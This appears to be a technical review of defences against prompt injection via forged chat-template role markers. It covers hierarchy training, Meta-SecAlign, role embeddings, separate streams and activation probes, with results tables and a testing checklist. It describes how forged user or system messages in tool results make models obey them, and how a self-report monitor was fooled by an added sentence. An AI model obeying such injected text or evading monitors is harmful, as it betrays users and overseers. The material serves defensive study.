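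3. Put the same request in a tool result, using the encoding, escaping and reasoning settings of the live system. Check the token ids to make sure that no reserved id got through.
4. Test user-style text without markers, forged markers around neutral text, and both together. Include forged user messages as well as forged system messages.
5. Report the injection rate, the control rate and their ratio, with the number of cases. A ratio based on a low control rate is very uncertain.
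6. Keep some forgeries out of any training data, and use those to judge whether a fine-tuned model has improved.

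## Training and monitoring models to keep roles apart

Careful encoding can't stop a model from obeying forged user messages made entirely of ordinary tokens. Developers can change the training data or how the model receives role information. Operators can also monitor the model's internal signals and step in when it attributes text to the wrong role.

| Method | What it changes | Who can apply it | Tested against forged markers? |
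|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-hierarchy training | Training data | The model's developer | Only fake system messages in plain words |
| Training to ignore instructions in data | Training data, plus a role for untrusted text | Anyone who can fine-tune the model | Imitation headings in ordinary text |
| Role vectors | The input vector of every token | Anyone who can retrain the model and modify the server | Not in the original studies |
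| Position gaps | The position numbers of tokens | Anyone who can retrain the model and modify the server | Not in the original study |
| Separate streams | The layout of the whole input | Anyone who can retrain the model and modify the server | No |
| Role probes | Nothing in the model | Anyone who can read the model's activations | Yes, in several styles |

The last column matters because a model trained against one kind of imitation can still be vulnerable to another, as the fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-27B in the previous section showed.

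### Training a model in whom to obey

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. In the first, lower-ranked instructions agreed with higher-ranked ones. The researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across messages of different rank and trained the model to answer the whole request. In the second, lower-ranked instructions conflicted with higher-ranked ones, and they trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instructions.

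Training the model to follow the hierarchy improved its resistance to system message extraction by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. Describing the hierarchy in the system message without this training was much less effective. However, the trained model also refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks. A few of the test attacks were disguised as notes from the system, but none used forged chat template markers.

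OpenAI's newer training set uses a more precise version of the rule. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start with the set *B*₀ of all possible responses and go through the roles in order: system, developer, user, tool. If *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that role *i* permits, then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if some response is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message requires JSON, the user asks for Spanish, and a web page contains an instruction to write plain prose. The model should respond with JSON in Spanish, since those two requirements are compatible, and ignore the page's instruction because it conflicts with the JSON requirement.

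Read literally, the rule would allow an instruction in the page to keep the answer under 100 words, because it doesn't conflict with any other instruction. Wallace and colleagues set a stricter policy in 2024, under which the model should ignore every instruction it finds while browsing or using a tool. Both policies depend on the model identifying the roles correctly.

Each task in IH-Challenge has a higher-ranked instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that checks the response. During training, a second model fills the slot with attacks and adapts them to the trained model's current weaknesses. The tasks are easy, such as keeping a PIN secret or writing only valid JSON, so a failure nearly always means the model mishandled the conflict between the instruction and the message.

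After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, offering bonuses for success and allowing unlimited revisions. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. When a second copy of the trained model checked each response, their success rate fell to 7.1%.

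The training modestly reduced the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model in ordinary chats, from 71% to 66%, and its score for users' stylistic preferences, from 0.46 to 0.40. The training set also needs harmless requests that look forbidden, because a model can look more secure simply by refusing more. Without these requests, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score in safety tests dropped from 0.773 to 0.613.

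Guo and colleagues tested their model on an attack held out of training, which inserts a fake system message written in plain words. The trained model resisted it better than the original model did. The attack tests role spoofing, but it doesn't imitate a chat template, and most of the other evaluations put conflicting instructions in correctly labelled messages.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe training GPT-5.6 on attacks from an automated attacker. They trained on the weaker half of the attacks in each set and kept the stronger half for testing. On these and other held-out sets, GPT-5.6 withstood more than half of the attacks, and up to 89%. In a separate exercise with new scenarios, where the attacker could try repeatedly, fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded. This exercise tested the model without the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so the rate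 in practice may be lower. They still describe robustness as "far from solved".

The 4% figure combines many kinds of injection, so it doesn't show how GPT-5.6 handles forged message boundaries. OpenAI has trained models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 therefore had some of this training, yet it followed every forged user message in the simpler test by Edelman and colleagues. GPT-5.6 may do better because the attacker used in its training was stronger and could imitate a model's own reasoning, but it needs the same test.

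*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the instruction hierarchy to five levels of priority, where earlier published methods stopped at three or four. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) extends the training to instructions in images. Checking token ids can't catch a picture of a message marker, because the picture never passes through the text tokenizer. Only the model's training or a separate filter can help.

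### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Under an instruction hierarchy, a model has to follow some user instructions and not others. It seldom has reason to follow any instructions in a retrieved document or web page, so researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta have trained models to ignore all of them. Their first method, StruQ, put untrusted text in a separate message type. *SecAlign* (2024) then trained models to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions, but warns that this is not a standalone solution.

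The current version, *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), adds an "input" role to the chat template for untrusted text. The method relies on the server to prevent that text from closing its own message, using the encoders described earlier. Training teaches the model what the new role means.

In one training example, the user asks for a recipe, and the input message contains the word "Omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer is about yoga. For each answer *y*, let *m*(*y*) be the log-probability the model now gives it minus the log-probability the untrained copy gave it. Training minimises

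loss = −log σ(β[*m*(preferred) − *m*(rejected)]),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. At the start both *m* values are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 5 and lowers the other's by 5, the loss falls to −log σ(1), about 0.31. Because *m* compares the model with its earlier self, the loss rewards a shift between the two answers and does not require the model to find the preferred one likely in absolute terms.

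The original SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the untrusted text. Chen and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, regardless of its role. In agent tasks, the last instruction was often the user's real request, and the model then returned an empty reply.

Meta-SecAlign puts the injection at the beginning of the text in 45% of examples and at the end in another 45%. The remaining 10% contain a fake reply followed by a new instruction, with headings that imitate a change of speaker. The model writes both answers in each example before this training starts, so that training doesn't push it towards another model's style. Randomising the position raised the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed from 15.5% to 84.5%.

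The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B in percent.

| Measure | Untrained | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7 | 0 | 1.9 |
| InjecAgent attack success | 53.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AlpacaFarm attack success | 95.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SEP attack success | 99.7 | 12.4 | 4.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, text optimised against the model | 98.1 | 53.8 | 47.1 |

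SecAlign's zero attack success rate on AgentDojo is almost no evidence of security, because an agent that completes 6% of its tasks rarely completes the attacker's either. Meta-SecAlign's low rate is more convincing. The rise in completed tasks over the untrained model seems specific to this Llama model, which often got stuck repeating tool calls or made none. For each of four other models, the study either reports that training changed the completion rate by about two points or less, or gives no figure. All of the AgentDojo runs, and the InjecAgent runs in the table, also repeated the user's request after the tool output, which helps any model stay on its task.

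Two of the six kinds of attack in the AlpacaFarm and SEP tests use forged boundaries, with a fake reply and imitation headings that differ from the ones in training. A test case counts as a successful attack if any of the six works. The 0.5% success rate on AlpacaFarm is one case out of 208, so the forged headings almost never worked there. But the AgentDojo attack was a plainly worded demand for attention, so these results don't show how an agent trained with Meta-SecAlign would respond to a forged user message in its own chat format.

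Another gap is that Chen and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning switched off, and they say that reasoning models need a different kind of training. Zhan and colleagues found that forged markers in split encoding were so effective on Qwen3-8B because of the model's reasoning, so a low attack success rate measured without reasoning may not hold once an operator switches it on.

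The bottom row of the table shows that nearly half of attacks worked on the 70B model when the attacker had its weights and could optimise the injected text against them. An operator who publishes a fine-tuned model gives every attacker this access. Meta-SecAlign is still a practical starting point for teams that can fine-tune, since training the 70B model took seven hours on eight high-end graphics cards and the defence requires no extra computation when the model runs.

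### Putting the role on every token

Hierarchy training and SecAlign leave the input format mostly unchanged. A marker gives the role once, at the start of the message, and the model has to carry that information forward to every later token. Several researchers have tried supplying the role with each token instead.

Instructional Segment Embedding, a method from 2024, learns one vector for each role and adds it to the embedding of every token in that role's messages. ASIDE also separates instructions from data at the embedding layer. The server has to send the model a role number with each token id. A server that tracks untrusted spans for encoding already has the information it needs to do this.

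As a toy example, suppose a token's vector has only two numbers, one for its meaning and one for its role. For the word "send", the meaning number is 5. The role number is +1 if the word comes from the user and −1 if it comes from a tool. If the format relies on boundary markers alone, the role number is 0 in both cases.

| Where the word "send" appears | Boundary markers only | Role on every token |
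|---|---|---|
| In a real user message | (5, 0) | (5, +1) |
| In a tool result | (5, 0) | (5, −1) |
| In a tool result, after a forged user marker | (5, 0) | (5, −1) |

With boundary markers alone, the three vectors start out identical. The model's attention layers must find the right marker, which may be thousands of tokens back, while the forged marker is much closer. With a role on every token, the word after the forged marker has the same −1 as the rest of the tool result, and the attacker can't change that number by choosing different characters.

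In a real model, the role vector has thousands of entries that also encode the word's meaning, so later layers can mix the two or fail to use the role. Ordinary training data does little to prevent this, because its style and roles agree. A role vector therefore makes the correct rule easier to learn but doesn't force the model to use it. Training on conversations in which the style contradicts the role would encourage the model to use the rule.

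According to Edelman and colleagues, the studies of role vectors report better resistance to prompt injection but didn't test forged special tokens. The closest evidence is the experiment by Yang and colleagues described earlier. One model designed to represent data separately resisted almost every forged message, but another such model still obeyed many, so this design doesn't guarantee protection.

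Zhan and colleagues mention the more drastic idea of encoding instructions and data with incompatible sets of tokens. The same word would then have a different id in each set, so the separation would be built into the vocabulary.

### Gaps in the position numbers

A model also receives a number for each token's position in the sequence, and a server can use these numbers to separate messages. In *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025), Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models identified roles through shortcuts such as the type of task and closeness to the start of the text. To counter this, they marked role boundaries in the position numbers.

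For example, suppose a system message of three tokens is followed by a user message of three. Their positions are normally 0 to 2 and 3 to 5. If the server adds a gap of 100 between messages, the user's tokens move to positions 103 to 105, while the text and the number of tokens stay the same. Many models use the distance between two tokens when calculating attention, so each user token now appears at least 101 steps from the system message and at most two steps from the other user tokens.

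As with a role vector, an attacker can't create the gap by typing, because a forged marker in a web page doesn't add a gap before the text that follows it. But the gap is less explicit than a role vector. It separates messages without identifying their senders, so the model still needs the markers for that. Two tokens in the same long tool result can also be more than 101 steps apart, so the model can't always tell from distance alone whether they belong to different messages.

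The method addresses the position shortcut directly, so it fits well with the randomised injections in Meta-SecAlign. Edelman and colleagues list it among the changes that nobody had tested against forged markers, so whether it helps against them is unknown.

### A separate stream for each role

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single token sequence with a table that has one column for each role, such as system, user and assistant. At every step, the model reads one new token in each input column and writes one in each output column. Each token can depend on everything in earlier rows, across all columns. The model can therefore begin to answer while the user is still typing, which was the main purpose of the design.

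Each column numbers its own positions from zero, and each has a learned vector that the model adds to all of its tokens. The vector for token *t* in stream *h* is

*x* = embedding of the token + *e*ₕ,

where *e*ₕ depends only on the stream. This is the same addition as in the role-vector methods, combined with a new layout. Messages no longer need boundary markers to identify the role, because the column does so. A forged marker in the user's column would be an imitation of something that the format doesn't contain.

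For the security test, the team trained two versions of each of two base models on the same ordinary instructions, one with everything in a single sequence and one with separate streams. The training data included no attacks. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, one sequence | Qwen2.5-7B, streams | Qwen3-4B, one sequence | Qwen3-4B, streams |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
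| TensorTrust (direct injection) | 75.6 | 54.8 | 74.6 | 47.1 |
| Gandalf (extracting a password) | 97.6 | 96.2 | 98.8 | 95.7 |
| StruQ, in-domain (indirect injection) | 76.0 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 41.9 |

The drop of 34 to 39 points on indirect injection is large for a change that involved no security training, and the models followed ordinary instructions about as well as before, or better. But more than 40% of the indirect attacks still worked, and results on the password test barely changed. A model can identify which column a request came from and still follow it, so separate streams would need to be combined with training on whose instructions to follow.

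Su and colleagues changed the layout, position numbers and role vectors together, so their comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. They put every attack in the user's column and counted it as successful if the model broke its system instruction. The test therefore left out the most important case for agents, where text from a web page in a tool column is written to look like a user message. Edelman and colleagues point out that it also left out forged special tokens.

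The models were small, and Su and colleagues call the training data tiny by current standards. Anyone building an agent now would have to retrain the model and replace much of the serving software to use streams. The idea is more interesting for future models, which could also restrict what one stream may read from another. The team suggests such one-way connections for security but did not build them.

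### Monitoring what the model believes

An operator who can't retrain the model can try to detect when it gets a role wrong. The server records who sent each message, so a monitor only needs to determine which role the model assigned to it. If that role doesn't match the sender, something in the message caused the error.

Edelman and colleagues first quoted part of a tool result and had the user ask the model whether the user had sent it. This worked until the attacker anticipated the question and added a sentence telling the model how to answer. The team then trained linear probes to estimate whether the model treats each token as part of a tool result.

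The table compares both methods on 1,000 conversations per condition. It shows the percentage of tool results in which each method found text that the model attributed to someone other than the tool.

| Conversation | Gemma 4 31B, asked | Gemma 4 31B, probe | Qwen3.5-27B, asked | Qwen3.5-27B, probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No injection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Role spoofing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
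| Role spoofing, plus the sentence about how to answer | 0 | 100 | 25 | 100 |

Asking also requires an extra exchange with the model for each piece of text. The probe adds very little work because it uses numbers the model already computes.

### Why random text made good training data

Edelman and colleagues trained the probe on generated conversations that had real markers but filled each message with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Messages were typically about 40 tokens long, and the order of the roles was also random. The probe took activations from every layer as input and learned to separate tool text from user and assistant text. Its training data contained no injections. Random content worked better than anything else the team tried, a result they call surprising and don't explain.

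A likely reason is that the labels are more accurate for random tokens. The probe should learn which role the model assigns to each token, but nobody can label that directly, so the team used the true roles. The two match only if nothing in the text misleads the model. If a natural passage between tool markers sounds like a user, the model may assign it the user role, and the tool label is then wrong for training the probe. Random tokens have no recognisable style, so the markers are the only cue, and the role the model assigns should match the label almost every time.

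Random content also prevents the probe from learning shortcuts of its own. A probe trained on real conversations could score well by recognising JSON or polite requests. Its output would then reflect the text's format or style, whether or not these had misled the model about the text's role.

Ye and colleagues also separated content from role, but they trained their probes on single messages. In whole conversations the role changes many times, so the probe has to track a signal that changes at each boundary and can't rely on features of a lone message near the start of the sequence. Edelman and colleagues say that training on whole conversations turned an inconsistent research tool into a usable detector.

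One control supports the view that the probe tracks which role the model believes a piece of text has. The team replaced the forged markers in an injected tool result with real ones, which made the fake user turn genuine. In the example they show, the probe responded to the user and assistant text in both versions, as it should if the model had taken the forgery for real.

### How well the probes detect role spoofing

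The detector scores a tool result by the highest probe score of any token in it, so an attacker can't lower the score by surrounding the injection with harmless text. The operator sets a threshold, and a lower one catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

The clean test data consisted of 128 AgentDojo runs, 1,516 runs from the team's simpler test, and 512 ordinary agent conversations. The injected data covered AgentDojo and seven kinds of injection in the simpler test, ranging from text that only sounds like a user's to full forgeries with imitated special tokens. The team kept an injected case only if the model had carried out the attacker's task at least once in eight tries. This left about 3,900 cases for Gemma and 6,700 for Qwen.

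On both models, the probes caught more than 99% of the injections without a single false alarm. The detection rate can only rise as the threshold falls, so it stays above 99% all the way to a false positive rate of 1%. Three other kinds of probe did worse over this range:

- **Probes modelled on those of Ye and colleagues.** The team tried over 100 settings for each model and reported the best one.
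- **Classifiers trained on clean conversations and on injections without forged markers.** These did worse than classifiers that had also seen forged markers.
- **Classifiers trained on both kinds of injection.** These had seen attacks much like those in the test, and the role probes still beat them.

The comparison with the classifiers isn't quite even, because they learned from 800 conversations while each role probe learned from over 86,000 random ones. Part of the method's practical appeal is that random conversations take almost no effort to produce, while realistic injections are harder to collect. But the experiment can't show how classifiers would perform with as much data.

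Even with no false alarms in roughly 2,150 clean samples, the true rate could be as high as about 0.14%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. A service that reads a million tool results a day might then face up to 1,400 false alarms, which is too many to send to a person and probably too many to block without explanation. Operators should measure the rate on their own traffic, including documentation about chat formats and saved chat logs, because such text often contains other people's user messages.

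The probe is specific to one model's activations, so a new version of the model needs a new probe. Edelman and colleagues tested two open-weight models. They tried a sentence meant to defeat the self-report method, but did not test text that an attacker had optimised against the probe itself. An attacker can download an open model and train a similar probe, so this is the most important test still to run before relying on the detector alone.

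### Probes in a commercial model

Anthropic already uses related probes. According to Edelman and colleagues, its system card for Claude Opus 5 discusses linear probes that detect and flag injected instructions. A role probe instead checks for a disagreement about the sender. An injection detector could catch an attack that doesn't imitate any role, which a role probe can't do, but it has to learn what injections look like and may miss unfamiliar ones.

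For the system card, Anthropic also tested how well the model resists prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that attack success falls to about zero when the model's training, the probes and Claude Code's Auto Mode work together.

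These figures and the simpler test by Edelman and colleagues, in which Opus 5 obeyed every forged user message, can both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. The browser result concerns Anthropic's own software, while that test gave the attacker unusual freedom over the tool result. Cherny's figure covers several defences together, so it doesn't show what the probes contribute. A company that builds on Opus 5 through the programming interface should therefore ask Anthropic whether the probes run there and what happens when one raises an alarm. It should also test forged user messages in its own application.

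Tuning can't make a role probe flag a model that correctly identifies an instruction as coming from a web page but follows it anyway, because the role the model assigns to the text matches the server's record. System designs can protect against this case as well if they isolate untrusted data from an agent's control flow, so that the data can't steer the agent's actions.
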